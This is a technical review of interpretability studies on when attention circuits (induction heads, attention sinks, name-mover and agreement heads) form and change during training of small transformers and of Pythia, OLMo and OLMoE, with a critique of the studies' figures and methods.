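The four heads that stood out by step 800 were still essential at step 10,000. At step 4,000, removing those four lowered accuracy to 0.151, and removing all 16 heads in layer 0 lowered it only slightly further, to 0.129, so the four heads included nearly everything in that layer that mattered to the task. The control at step 10,000 is weaker than the other two because it uses heads from the last two layers, so it doesn't test whether other heads in layer 0 had become important by then.

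On this seed, the signal that Xu calls predictive did not precede the behaviour. Accuracy had already reached 0.05 at step 400, when the effective ranks were still low. By step 800, accuracy was 0.98 in the ablation results but 0.5 in Xu's description of the learning curve. Xu does not explain the difference, but on either figure the signal and the accuracy rose together. Xu also measured the change in effective rank between steps 200 and 1,000, when the model learned the task. A researcher would need some measure of performance to choose that period.

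The pattern screen gives a less complete result. At step 4,000, the four heads gave between 14% and 27% of their attention to the codeword, with selectivities of 42, 43, 76 and 95. The screen would have kept only two of them at the threshold of 50 that Xu uses for induction circuits in larger models. If the four heads count as the circuit, precision would be perfect and recall would be 1/2.

Removing heads one at a time would have been even more misleading. At step 4,000, removing each of the four heads separately lowered accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25, a total of 0.37, while removing all four together lowered it by 0.69. Singh and colleagues found even more redundancy in their image task, where all eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because the others could make up for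 it, but that head could also do the task almost alone, with 98% accuracy.

That strongest head was also the first to emerge, so finding the first induction head during training would have identified the most useful one in the finished model. The order in which the other heads emerged was harder to predict. Singh and colleagues retrained the model with only one second-layer head switched on at a time. Each head learned the task, though more slowly than the full set, and the head that emerged second in the full model was the third slowest when trained alone. The extra heads seem to speed up learning even though the finished model doesn't need most of them. Recall therefore depends on whether the final circuit is defined to include heads that the model uses but doesn't need.

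Xu also measured when heads emerged in a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, trained on ordinary web text. The first phase of training, before a change of dataset, lasted 17,600 steps and left 89 checkpoints, one every 200 steps. Xu classified 30 heads in the finished model and found the first checkpoint at which each head's effective rank exceeded 15. All five induction heads passed this threshold at one of two consecutive checkpoints, step 800 or step 1,000, about 5% of the way through this phase. Their mean of 840 implies that four passed it at step 800 and one at step 1,000.

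The previous-token heads were more spread out, appearing between steps 800 and 4,600, with a mean of 1,556. Induction needs some of these heads before it can start, but evidently not all of them. A search at step 1,000 might therefore find the whole last stage of the mechanism but miss previous-token heads that appear later.

The final heads began to vary their output at these dates, but a researcher could not necessarily have recognised them then. Some previous-token heads, and some heads that attend mainly to the current token, also crossed the threshold at step 800, so effective rank alone would not have separated the three types. Xu started from heads in the finished model, so the dates don't cover any heads that looked promising at step 1,000 and later dropped out.

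### Whether one run can stand in for another

In the addition task, different seeds led to the same algorithm but not to the same components. Nanda and colleagues trained five models, each of which used three to five key frequencies. Of the ten pairs of models, seven had no frequency in common and three shared just one. A researcher who found the circuit in a pilot run therefore wouldn't know where to look for it in the next model. The timing also varied. All five models finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but their circuits formed at different times.

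Xu's codeword models differed even in which layers the selected heads were in. On the first seed they were all in layer 0, while on the other five they were in layers 5 to 7. Some head numbers recur, such as head 13 of layer 7, which was selected on three seeds. This is probably a coincidence. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, since two heads in the same layer could swap all their weights without changing what the model computes.

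At step 2,000, the model from a second seed had an accuracy of 0.526. Removing its own four selected heads lowered this to 0.273. Removing instead the layer-0 heads with the same numbers as those selected on the first seed lowered it to 0.251. This contradicts Xu's statement in a figure caption that heads selected on one seed have no effect in a model from another. The statement does hold in the other direction, since removing the second seed's heads from the first model changed almost nothing.

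Xu concludes that both models use the same four layer-0 heads. But Xu reports no ablation of other layer-0 heads in the second model, so perhaps ablating any four would have done similar damage. This seems more likely, since head numbers are arbitrary. In either case, effective rank missed heads in the second model that mattered as much as the ones it found. The signal was also weaker in the second model, where the effective rank of the selected heads changed by only 9 to 11, less than the change of 12 in the head that Xu left out in the first model. Xu tabulates this comparison for only two of the six seeds, so it is unclear how often the method misses part of a circuit.

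To compare heads across runs without relying on their numbers, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched them by what they attend to. They studied 26 model designs. For those with two, four or eight layers, they trained 50 copies each from different seeds, and for the largest, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, they trained five. They compared the attention of two heads on the same prompts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap. For each head h, they looked for the most similar head h′ in the same layer of each other copy and averaged the results:

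stability(h) = average over the other copies of max_h′ similarity(h, h′)

In a typical eight-layer model, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly but left the same dip. The dip was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. In the later layers, the unstable heads tended to be more important to the model than the stable ones beside them, so a researcher cannot dismiss them as unused capacity. Training with a form of weight decay made the heads substantially more stable.

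Two heads can have a high similarity score and still differ in a way that matters to a circuit. Suppose both give 90% of their attention to the first token, but one gives the remaining 10% to the token that induction requires and the other to an irrelevant token. Their cosine similarity at that position is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, although only one of them could help with induction. The method also allows several heads in one model to match the same head in another. Stability can therefore overstate how well a circuit recurs, which makes the dip in the middle layers more informative than the high scores elsewhere.

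Even if two runs had similar attention patterns, the connections between their heads could differ. Singh and colleagues took the finished first layer from one run and trained a new second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster when the first came from a run with the same initial weights than from one with different weights. Both kinds of first layer recorded the preceding token, but in different directions, and the initial weights had already made some of those directions easier for the second layer to read.

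A pilot run can therefore suggest which types of head to expect, but a researcher still has to find the particular heads in the new run. Bali and colleagues compared only finished models, so their results do not show whether partly trained copies resemble each other more or less than finished ones do.

### Short runs and single tasks

These experiments take little compute to repeat. A standard training run took Singh and colleagues about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so they could retrain a model with one part changed and observe the effect on learning, which ablating a saved checkpoint cannot show. The drawbacks are that the task has few possible solutions and the run may end before the circuit has faced much competition.

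Xu also used a harder test, with longer gaps between the code and the question and with distracting tokens. In the first seed, accuracy on this test fell from 0.939 at step 800 to 0.221 at step 4,000, although the four heads remained essential for the ordinary test throughout. A researcher who extracted the circuit at step 800 would have described an ability to retrieve codes over long gaps that the model had mostly lost by step 4,000.

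New components can also form late in training. In their six-layer model without MLP blocks, Olsson and colleagues noticed a head that developed in the second half of training. Removing it changed the model's predictions much as if the earlier jump had been undone, although it was not an induction head. They could not explain it. Even a perfectly accurate search for induction heads during the jump would have missed this head.

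A circuit might disappear after it has formed. Singh and colleagues cite their group's 2023 finding that a model's ability to learn from its context can fade with long training. They suggest this happens where several solutions compete. Their 2024 task rules out one competing solution, because its labels are random and the model cannot store a fixed label for each image in its weights. In natural text, a model can often predict a word either by copying it from the context or by recalling it from training. To find out whether an early induction circuit persists when recall is also possible, researchers need a task that allows both solutions and a training run long enough for recall to replace copying.

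## Induction heads traced through three public training runs

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, June 2026) follows induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Unlike the small experiments, these were long training runs on natural text. The study is the most direct test so far of whether an early checkpoint contains the final circuit. The result is encouraging when measured by recall but not when measured by overlap.

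Xu chose about ten checkpoints from each run (eight for OLMoE), spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. At each one, Xu applied the pattern screen to every head, using the same 2,000 sequences and the usual induction threshold of 50. The final circuits consist of the ten heads that pass in the finished models: three in Pythia (L4.H4, L7.H0 and L7.H1), three in OLMo (L2.H11, L4.H12 and L12.H8) and four in OLMoE (L5.H10, L7.H0, L9.H8 and L12.H14). L7.H0 means head 0 of layer 7, with both numbers counted from 0.

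### When the final heads first pass the screen

The recall figures give the first checkpoint at which a given share of the final circuit passes.

| Model | Heads in the final circuit | One-third (billion tokens) | Two-thirds (billion tokens) | All (billion tokens) | Two-thirds, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 80 | 2.0% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 2 | 10 | 3,048 | 0.3% |
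| OLMoE | 4 | 20 | 41 | 1,677 | 0.8% |

Xu concludes that finding most of the circuit does not require the finished model. OLMo reaches two-thirds earliest as a percentage of its run because that run was so long, but Pythia gets there after fewer tokens. These dates are upper limits, because the decisive head could have formed at any time since the previous sampled checkpoint, which was at 1 billion tokens for Pythia, 2 billion for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE.

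Two entries in the table are doubtful. The OLMoE circuit has four heads, so its recall cannot be two-thirds; the nearest possible values are 1/2 and 3/4. Xu describes the milestone at 41 billion tokens as two heads out of four, but the overlap figures imply that two final heads had already passed at 20 billion, so the 41 billion date probably marks the third. The first Pythia entry lists a final head as passing at 0.5 billion tokens, but Xu dates the first induction heads to about 6 billion. Only L7.H1 could have passed that early, because L4.H4 had a selectivity of 0.2 at 0.5 billion and L7.H0 was still missing at 6 billion. If L7.H1 did pass then, Xu's date for the first induction heads is wrong.

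The last head took much longer to appear. Recall became complete 27% of the way through Pythia's run and 33% of the way through OLMoE's. In OLMo, this happened between 1,350 billion tokens and the end of the run. Xu says that heads that appear late are often hovering near the threshold. That description fits OLMo's L12.H8, which finishes at 56, but not Pythia's L7.H0, which reaches 113.

L12.H8 may not matter much to induction. When Xu removed only the other two OLMo heads in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, correct answers fell from 20 in 2,000 to one. Removing L12.H8 as well made no difference, but with only one correct answer left, the test could hardly have detected a further drop. If the other two heads are the circuit, OLMo's recall was probably complete at 10 billion tokens instead of 3,048 billion. L12.H8 may also have a different main role, since *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal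 Structure* lists it among the five OLMo heads that most favour the correct name in the name task.

Xu computed all these figures by starting from the final heads and looking back. Someone with only the early checkpoint could list the heads that pass the screen but would not know how many of them would last.

### Effective rank rises first

Xu also reports that a head's effective rank rises before the head acquires its induction pattern. The main example is L4.H4, the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia model. The last column below gives the estimated share of L4.H4's attention on the induction target B. The estimate is calculated from the selectivity, assuming selectivity compares attention on B with the average attention on all other positions.

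| Billion tokens | Step | Effective rank | Induction selectivity | Attention on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 64 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| 0.54 | 256 | 27 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1.07 | 512 | 13 | 3.9 | 1.5% |
| 6.29 | 3,000 | 48 | 172 | 40% |
| 21 | 10,000 | 36 | 151 | 37% |
| 80 | 38,000 | 26 | 148 | 37% |
| 300 | 143,000 | 28 | 182 | 42% |

By 0.54 billion tokens, the head's output varied widely between sequences. But the head gave B less attention than it gave a typical position, so the variation had little to do with induction. Effective rank then halved before the induction pattern appeared. Someone tracking effective rank at 0.54 billion tokens could have told that the head had started to respond to the text, but not what it would end up doing.

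Xu estimates that selectivity takes about twelve times as many tokens to rise as effective rank does, 6.3 billion compared with 0.54 billion. These are the first checkpoints at which each change is visible. Effective rank could have risen at any point between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity could have passed 50 at any point between 1.07 and 6.29 billion. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 47.

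Another measurement in the same paper narrows the dates. Xu measured the screen's noise level on Pythia at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The strongest head had an induction selectivity of 125, and the highest of the 500 values for random targets was 7.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Xu does not identify the head. If it was L4.H4, reading the dates the same way gives a lead of about fourfold.

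Whichever head it was, Pythia had an induction head by 2.1 billion tokens, about a third of the way to Xu's formation date. Olsson and colleagues say induction heads generally form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so 2.1 billion is slightly before that range and Xu's date is slightly after it. The timing may depend little on model size, since Tigges and colleagues found that other types of head emerge at similar token counts in Pythia models of different sizes.

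For L4.H4, effective rank does rise first, by a factor of at least two. Xu says that effective rank rose at least one checkpoint before selectivity passed 50 in all ten final heads, but this is harder to check for the others. According to the recall and overlap figures, one OLMo head and two OLMoE heads had already passed 50 at the first public checkpoint of their runs, so there is no earlier public checkpoint that could show their effective rank rising first.

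A rise in effective rank is not specific to induction either. In the attention sinks Xu plotted, the rise came two to four checkpoints before the sink pattern, compared with one or two before the induction pattern in induction heads. In previous-token heads, the rise and the pattern appeared at the same checkpoint. Effective rank also rose in heads that joined the induction circuit and later left it, then fell as they lost the pattern. Effective rank might help a researcher decide which heads to watch, but it cannot replace the screen or show which heads will stay in the circuit.

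### The formation circuit and the final circuit

Xu screened every head from scratch at each checkpoint to find the heads that pass early but do not last. The formation circuit is the set of heads that pass at the first checkpoint where any head passes. Its overlap with the final circuit was 0.33 in both Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

The sizes of the sets follow from these figures and the heads Xu names. In Pythia, L4.H4 and L5.H7 pass at formation and L7.H0 does not, so the formation circuit has at least two heads and contains at most two of the final three. An overlap of 1/3 therefore requires five heads to pass, two of them in the final circuit, since the two sets then contain six different heads. Recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/5. OLMoE's formation circuit also has five heads, two of which belong to the final four, so precision is again 2/5 and recall is 1/2.

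According to Xu, heads join the circuit in OLMo and none leave, so an overlap of 1/3 means that one head passed at formation and two joined later. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. Pythia has the same overlap for the opposite reason. A search at formation would have returned three extra heads in Pythia and missed two in OLMo.

| Model | Head | Selectivity at formation | Selectivity at the end | What happened |
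|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | L4.H4 | 172 | 182 | stayed |
| Pythia 1B | L5.H7 | 164 | close to 50 | became an attention sink |
| OLMo 1B | L12.H8 | 1 | 56 | joined |
| OLMoE | L7.H15 | 165 | 3 | became a duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE | L6.H1 | 156 | 1 | became a duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE | L10.H2 | 59 | 20 | became an attention sink |
| OLMoE | L9.H8 | 25 | 165 | joined |

Heads that were highly selective when they formed did not always remain induction heads. In Pythia, L4.H4 and L5.H7 were almost equally selective at formation, but one became the strongest induction head in the finished model and the other stopped being an induction head. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads at 20 billion tokens later lost the induction pattern almost completely.

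L5.H7 is less clear-cut than those two. Xu describes it as decaying to the screen threshold, meaning its attention on B fell from about 39% to roughly 16%. A slightly lower threshold might still include it. But changing the threshold does not make the circuits match well, since Xu found overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5 for all thresholds from 30 to 100.

The OLMo results are inconsistent. Xu dates formation to about 10 billion tokens, and the recall figures show two final heads passing at that point. Those must have been the only two, because three heads first pass together at 23 billion tokens, so the overlap should be 2/3 rather than the published 1/3. The published value fits the checkpoint at 2 billion tokens, where one final head passes. That is OLMo's first public checkpoint, so the head may have formed even earlier.

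The claim that no heads leave OLMo's circuit has a similar problem. If three heads pass at 23 billion tokens but the three final heads do not all pass until the end, at least one of the heads at 23 billion is not among the final three and must have dropped out, so OLMo would have some turnover too. Xu could resolve this by listing the heads that pass at each checkpoint.

The published overlap for Pythia also starts from the wrong checkpoint, step 3,000. By Xu's definition, the formation circuit should come from step 1,000, where at least one head has a selectivity far above 50. Xu does not report which heads pass at step 1,000, so the overlap between Pythia's first induction circuit and its final one is still unknown.

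Heads other than induction heads also change. OLMoE had 37 heads at formation that attended strongly to the current token. Later, 22 of them lost the pattern and 29 other heads acquired it, which gives an overlap of 15/66, or 0.23. In Pythia and OLMo, fewer than ten heads left this group or the previous-token group. The difference may be related to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, but one such model is not enough to tell.

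### What became of the heads that left

A head can stop attending to B and still help the model predict it. Xu therefore ablated the heads that stopped attending to B, once when they formed and again at the end of training, and measured the change in induction accuracy.

| Heads removed | Pattern at the end | Change at formation (points) | Change at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three departed heads | attention sink | −10.2 | +0.3 |
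| Pythia: three final heads | induction | not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: three departed heads | mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: L6.H1 alone | duplicate-token | not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: L10.H2 alone | attention sink | not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | induction | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMoE: L3.H15 alone | duplicate-token | not reported | −3.2 |

Removing the three final heads from the finished Pythia model reduces its correct answers from 81 to five, while removing the three departed heads adds about six, no more than removing random heads from the same layers might. The departed heads do not seem to act as a backup either, since they were still in place when the final heads were removed and the score fell. An early search in Pythia would therefore have found three heads that mattered at the time but had no measurable role in this task by the end of training.

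In OLMoE, L6.H1 shifted its attention from the token after the earlier A to the earlier A itself, which made it a duplicate-token head. The screen no longer selects it, but removing it alone still reduces the finished model's correct answers from 96 to 34. Removing L10.H2, which became a sink, reduces them by only about six. Xu infers that when the screen stops selecting a head, the head's new role determines whether it still matters, not the model's architecture. The evidence is thin because L6.H1 is the only new duplicate-token head that Xu ablated separately. Xu removed L7.H15 only as part of the group.

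L3.H15 adds some support. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint Xu examined, and its induction selectivity never rose above 1. Removing it from the finished model lowers the number of correct answers by 64, or 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.48 points for random heads in the same layer. So the screen missed a head that matters to induction, and would have missed it at any checkpoint.

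Xu explains this by treating the detection of the earlier A as one step of induction. In the mechanism that Olsson and colleagues describe, an induction head finds B using information that a previous-token head has written at B's position, so no separate head has to locate the earlier A. OLMoE may use a different mechanism, or both. The order of the layers is consistent with Xu's explanation, since L3.H15 comes before all four final heads and L6.H1 before three of them. But ablation shows only that the model needs these heads. A researcher could test whether they guide the induction heads by patching their output and checking whether later heads still attend to B.

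If duplicate-token heads belong to the circuit, OLMoE's turnover is smaller than the overlap suggests. Together, the formation and final circuits contain seven heads, two of which they share. Counting L6.H1 as a member throughout raises the overlap from 2/7 to 3/7, or 0.43. If L7.H15 also still matters, the overlap rises to 4/7, or 0.57. Some heads that Xu counts as late additions may also have contributed before they passed the screen. Removing them at formation lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and one of them, L9.H8, already had a selectivity of 25.

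A head can become a sink and still take part in induction. Xu classifies all eight heads in layer 4 of Pythia as sinks by the end of training, and these must include L4.H4, the strongest induction head. The same applies to L4.H12 in OLMo, where all 16 heads in layer 4 are sinks. Like the Pythia 410M head that the screen would otherwise have excluded, these heads attend mainly to the first token but still matter to induction. The departed heads differ because they also lost most or all of their attention to B.

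Both models lost more than half of their accuracy on this test after formation, although Xu calls the ability to do induction stable through training. Removing three heads from Pythia at formation lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so accuracy must have been at least 10.2% then. In the finished model it is 4.05%. OLMoE went from at least 10.3% to 4.80%. Heads might have left the circuits partly because the models became worse at continuing patterns of random tokens, which ordinary text rarely requires. In that case, the circuits changed along with the behaviour, which is weaker evidence of turnover than a change of heads at constant accuracy.

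### Attention sinks form later

Most sinks formed well after the first induction heads. OLMo had no sinks at 23 billion tokens, when three induction heads first passed the screen. Sinks made up 7.4% of its heads at 117 billion tokens, 70.3% at 264 billion and 80.9% at the end of training. In OLMoE, the share grew from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42.2% at 104 billion, 50.8% at 419 billion and 75.8% at the end, and in Pythia it grew from 10.9% at 6 billion to 46.1% at 80 billion and 57.8% at the end.

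Xu concludes that induction heads and sinks form in two separate transitions, with sinks forming after 10 to 20 times as many tokens in the two AI2 models. The order seems well supported, but the size of the gap depends on which milestones are chosen. Xu measures from the first checkpoint with at least three induction heads to the first where half of all heads are sinks. If the sink threshold were 40%, the gap in OLMoE would shrink from 21-fold to about fivefold. In OLMo, measuring from the first induction head, at 2 billion tokens, would widen the gap from about 11-fold to 132-fold.

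The late timing agrees with *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), which reports that sinks appear only after effective optimisation on enough data. The paper also suggests that sinks form because a head's total attention is fixed, so attention not needed elsewhere goes to the first token. Models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when they used a form of attention with no fixed total. If this is right, a head that becomes a sink is mostly idle on the text in question, which would explain why Pythia's departed heads stopped mattering.

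Every layer with an induction head at the end of training also contained at least one sink. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers and reached the lower ones late or not at all. None of the three models had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint. In Pythia's layer 4, none of the eight heads was a sink at 6 billion tokens, but seven were at 21 billion. L4.H4 kept its induction pattern through this change, and its selectivity fell only from 172 to 151. L5.H7 lost its induction pattern, and by the end of training seven of the eight heads in its layer were sinks.

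Early checkpoints have a small advantage for a researcher who sorts heads by their strongest attention pattern, since at 23 billion tokens OLMo had no attention sinks to mask other patterns.

Xu found that the set of sinks only grew, unlike the induction circuit. By the same method of comparison, the number of sinks rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no head stopped being a sink. OLMo may have one exception, because Xu elsewhere dates its first sink to 10 billion tokens but reports none at 23 or 52 billion. Using the early sinks to predict the final ones would give a precision of 1 in all three models, but a recall of only 11% in Pythia, 5% in OLMo and 2% in OLMoE.

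The jump in OLMo from 7.4% to 70.3% may be less abrupt than it looks. Xu describes the two checkpoints as adjacent, but they are 70,000 steps apart, and AI2 announced a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. Measuring the 69 checkpoints between them could show whether sinks spread suddenly or over many billions of tokens. Xu also contrasts the jump with the gradual rise in OLMoE and attributes the difference to architecture, but the two models' training data also differed, according to AI2's model cards.

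### One run of each model

The developers trained each of these models once. Xu acknowledges that which heads stay or leave probably depends on the random seed, as it did in the 51-million-parameter model. The rate of turnover could also vary between runs. In Pythia and OLMoE, five heads each passed at formation and three of those later left, but that agreement comes from only two runs and few heads. If one more of Pythia's early heads had stayed, the overlap would have been 3/6 instead of 2/6.

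The low accuracy of the finished models is another limit. OLMo gave only 20 correct answers, which makes it hard to compare one group of heads with another, and Xu reports no ablations of heads that joined or left OLMo's circuit. For Pythia and OLMoE, Xu compared the final ablations with ablations of four to eight sets of random heads. This is a reasonable safeguard, but there are too few sets to measure the spread of the random results precisely. Xu gives no such comparison for the losses of about 10 points at formation, so ablating random heads in the same layers might produce part of those losses.

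Some evidence suggests that the heads found by the artificial test also matter in ordinary text. Xu removed OLMoE's four final induction heads and tested the finished model on web text, at points where the next word had appeared earlier in the passage. Accuracy fell 7.5 times as much as it did after removing random heads from the same layers. Xu did not repeat this test at earlier checkpoints, so the heads that leave the circuit on random tokens might still copy words in natural text, or might have stopped at a different time.

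The easiest improvement would be to use more checkpoints. Pythia has public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, both within the interval where Xu places the formation of its induction heads, and Xu had already screened the first for the noise measurement. Listing the heads that pass at both would correct the formation date and show whether L5.H7 was there from the start. For a fairer test of early identification, a researcher could also set a rule for choosing heads at step 1,000, such as keeping the three with the highest selectivity, before checking how many of the chosen heads remain at step 143,000.

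## Circuits extracted afresh at each checkpoint

Induction heads have a recognisable attention pattern, so researchers can look for it at every checkpoint. Most tasks have no such pattern, so the alternative is to run a full circuit search at each checkpoint and compare the results. Tigges and colleagues did this with EAP-IG on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and their 2024 study is the benchmark for later work. For the name task, they found that the algorithm stayed the same while the heads changed. Later studies of grammar and factual recall also found that heads change, and the work on grammar suggests that parts of an algorithm can change with them.

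### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues chose simple tasks that even small models can learn. Besides the name task and the greater-than task, they tested whether a model refers to Paul as "he" rather than "she", and whether it matches a verb to its subject, as in "The letters on the desk are". They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but didn't search for circuits in the two largest because it would have taken too much compute.

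Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens, and above a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On the name task, the two largest models learned more like the 160-million-parameter model than like the models in between. The heads also formed after similar numbers of tokens across models. Most models' induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Their name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the name task. Copy-suppression heads, which in Pythia help with the name task by lowering the score of the repeated name, formed in the same period.

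Researchers can therefore use a small model to decide when to look for a type of head in a larger one. But the Pythia models all saw the same data in the same order, which may be why their heads form at similar times. Tigges and colleagues tested no other model family. The timing is also imprecise, because Pythia has only about four public checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

To find when each role emerged, Tigges and colleagues scored every head in the circuit on how well it performed that role and summed the scores at each checkpoint. A total can stay high while the heads behind it change, so they also plotted the leading heads of Pythia-160m separately. L4.H6 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through the run. The main successor head, L5.H9, lost its role towards the end of training, just as L11.H0 became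 a stronger successor head. Performance on the tasks stayed stable. In earlier studies, which trained models on at most about 50 million tokens, the components seemed fixed once they had formed.

The name-mover test measures whether a head would copy a name if it attended only to that name. Tigges and colleagues passed the name through the head's output weights and counted how often it came out among the five highest-scoring tokens. A drop in this score means the head has stopped copying names, whatever it attends to. They scored only heads the search had placed in the circuit, so a head could also vanish from the plot because EAP-IG narrowly left it out at one checkpoint. That explanation is less plausible when the head stays missing over many checkpoints.

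### How the algorithm scores work

If L4.H6 stops moving names and the model still completes the sentences correctly, another head may have taken over the same step, or the model may have learned a different solution. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to distinguish these cases. This method changes one head's output and lets the change reach the answer only through chosen later heads.

For the sentence about Ana and Tom, the researcher replaces one S-inhibition head's output with its output from the altered sentence and holds every other head at its original output. This shows what input the name-movers would receive if only that S-inhibition head had changed. The researcher then runs the original sentence again, but gives the name-movers this altered input. The fall in the logit of "Ana" relative to "Tom" measures the S-inhibition head's effect through the name-movers.

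The scores compare such effects for three steps of the algorithm:

| Step | Effect of these heads | Divided by the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | name-mover and copy-suppression heads, directly on the logits | all heads, directly on the logits |
| Steering the name-movers | S-inhibition heads, through the name-movers | all heads, through the name-movers |
| Detecting the repeated name | induction and duplicate-token heads, through the S-inhibition heads | all heads, through the S-inhibition heads |

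The sums use absolute values, so effects in opposite directions do not cancel. If the absolute effects of the heads that write the answer add up to 2.1, and those of all heads add up to 3.0, the first score is 70%.

Tigges and colleagues classified the heads again at every checkpoint. If L4.H6 loses its role and another name-mover gains an effect of the same size, the numerator is still 2.1 and the score hardly changes. The score is meant to work this way, because it measures whether the model still has heads doing the step, not which heads they are.

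The scores did not shift dramatically in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even when the heads changed. The score for writing the answer stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. This is good evidence that the model kept using the algorithm when it lost a head such as L4.H6. Other changes are still possible, because a score of 50% means that half of the effect at that step comes from heads outside the described algorithm, and those heads could do something different at each checkpoint without changing the score.

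The test for the third step is also generous. A head counts as an induction or duplicate-token head if its score for either pattern is above average, and Tigges and colleagues confirmed this by inspecting the attention patterns. Many heads could meet that criterion while mainly doing something else. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads had to score at least 10%.

The measurements also begin only when every type of head is present in the circuit, so they show that the algorithm persists after it has formed, but not what a model does before then. Like Nanda and colleagues with modular addition, Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm's steps from the finished model and then looked for them at earlier checkpoints. They applied the scores only to the name task, so they established the algorithm's stability for just one of their four tasks.

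### What the overlap curves hide

For all four tasks, Tigges and colleagues also compared the circuits as sets of attention heads and MLP blocks. Their main figure shows the Jaccard overlap between each checkpoint's circuit and earlier ones, smoothed by the formula

smoothed overlap at t = 0.5 × overlap at t−1 + 0.5 × overlap at t.

If the overlap falls from 0.8 to 0.2 at one checkpoint and then returns to 0.8, the smoothed curve falls only to 0.5. A brief but nearly complete change of circuit therefore looks like a moderate dip. The curve can also hide gradual change, because it compares each checkpoint with the one just before it. By this measure, circuits fluctuated more in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models than in larger ones. The gendered-pronoun circuit changed significantly even late in training.

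An appendix figure is more relevant to early identification because it compares each checkpoint directly with the final circuit, without smoothing. The overlap in this figure fluctuates much more, and Tigges and colleagues conclude that components swap at every checkpoint. It also trends upwards, which they describe as a slow drift towards the final circuit. In a companion figure that compares weighted connections instead of sets of components, the overlap rises more smoothly and stays high at the end. They published all these overlaps only as curves, so it is hard to say how much of the final circuit was present at a given token count.

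The upward trend would appear even if the circuit kept changing at a constant rate, because later checkpoints have less time left to change before the end of training. Comparing pairs of checkpoints that are equally far apart would show whether the circuit settles down. If the circuits at 20 and 40 billion tokens overlap less than those at 260 and 280 billion, the circuit is settling.

Some of the fluctuation may come from changes in circuit size, since Tigges and colleagues report that the number of components sometimes varies considerably between checkpoints. The overlap of two sets is at most the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. If a search returns 20 components at one checkpoint and 40 at the next, the overlap is at most 0.5, even if all 20 are among the 40. Noise in EAP-IG also adds to the fluctuation, and estimating how much would require repeated searches at one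 checkpoint.

Overlap can also understate a change when a circuit consists mainly of MLP blocks, as Tigges and colleagues say the circuits for pronouns and subject-verb agreement do. These circuits still need at least one attention head to carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb, because MLP blocks cannot. If a circuit in Pythia 1B had all 16 MLP blocks and two heads, and the model replaced one head with another, the old and new circuits would share 17 of the 19 components found in either. Their overlap would be 0.89, although half of the heads that carry information between the words had changed.

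### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B

Such a change does happen in Pythia 1B. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev et al., 2026) followed subject-verb agreement in that model and in ten copies of Pythia-410m trained from different seeds. The test sentences put a second noun between subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", where the model should prefer "is" to "are". An answer counted as correct only if the model also chose the plural verb when "guard" became "guards".

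Every model was less than 2% accurate at step 512. Pythia 1B reached 99.0% by step 2,000, or 4 billion tokens, and finished training at 94.8%. Its remaining errors involved a second noun that differed in number from the subject. Judging by its behaviour, the model had learned the task after less than 2% of training.

To find the heads responsible, Yao and colleagues measured the gap G, the difference in log probability between the verb form that fits the original subject and the one that does not. They intervened on each head in two ways:

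necessity = (G − G with the head's output averaged) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the head's output swapped) / (G − G for the other sentence)

In the finished Pythia 1B, G is 3.48, so the right verb form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Replacing the output of L13.H7 with its average over many sentences lowers G to 1.15, which gives a necessity of 67%. Replacing it with the output from the sentence with the other subject, for which G is −3.48, lowers G to −1.25. The wrong verb form is now more probable, and the sufficiency is 68%.

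The table shows the lower of the two values for the three main heads. The last column gives the approximate number of MLP neurons at the subject that together reach 50% on both measures.

| Step | Billion tokens | L15.H7 | L15.H2 | L13.H7 | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 17 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
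| 18,000 | 38 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 105 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

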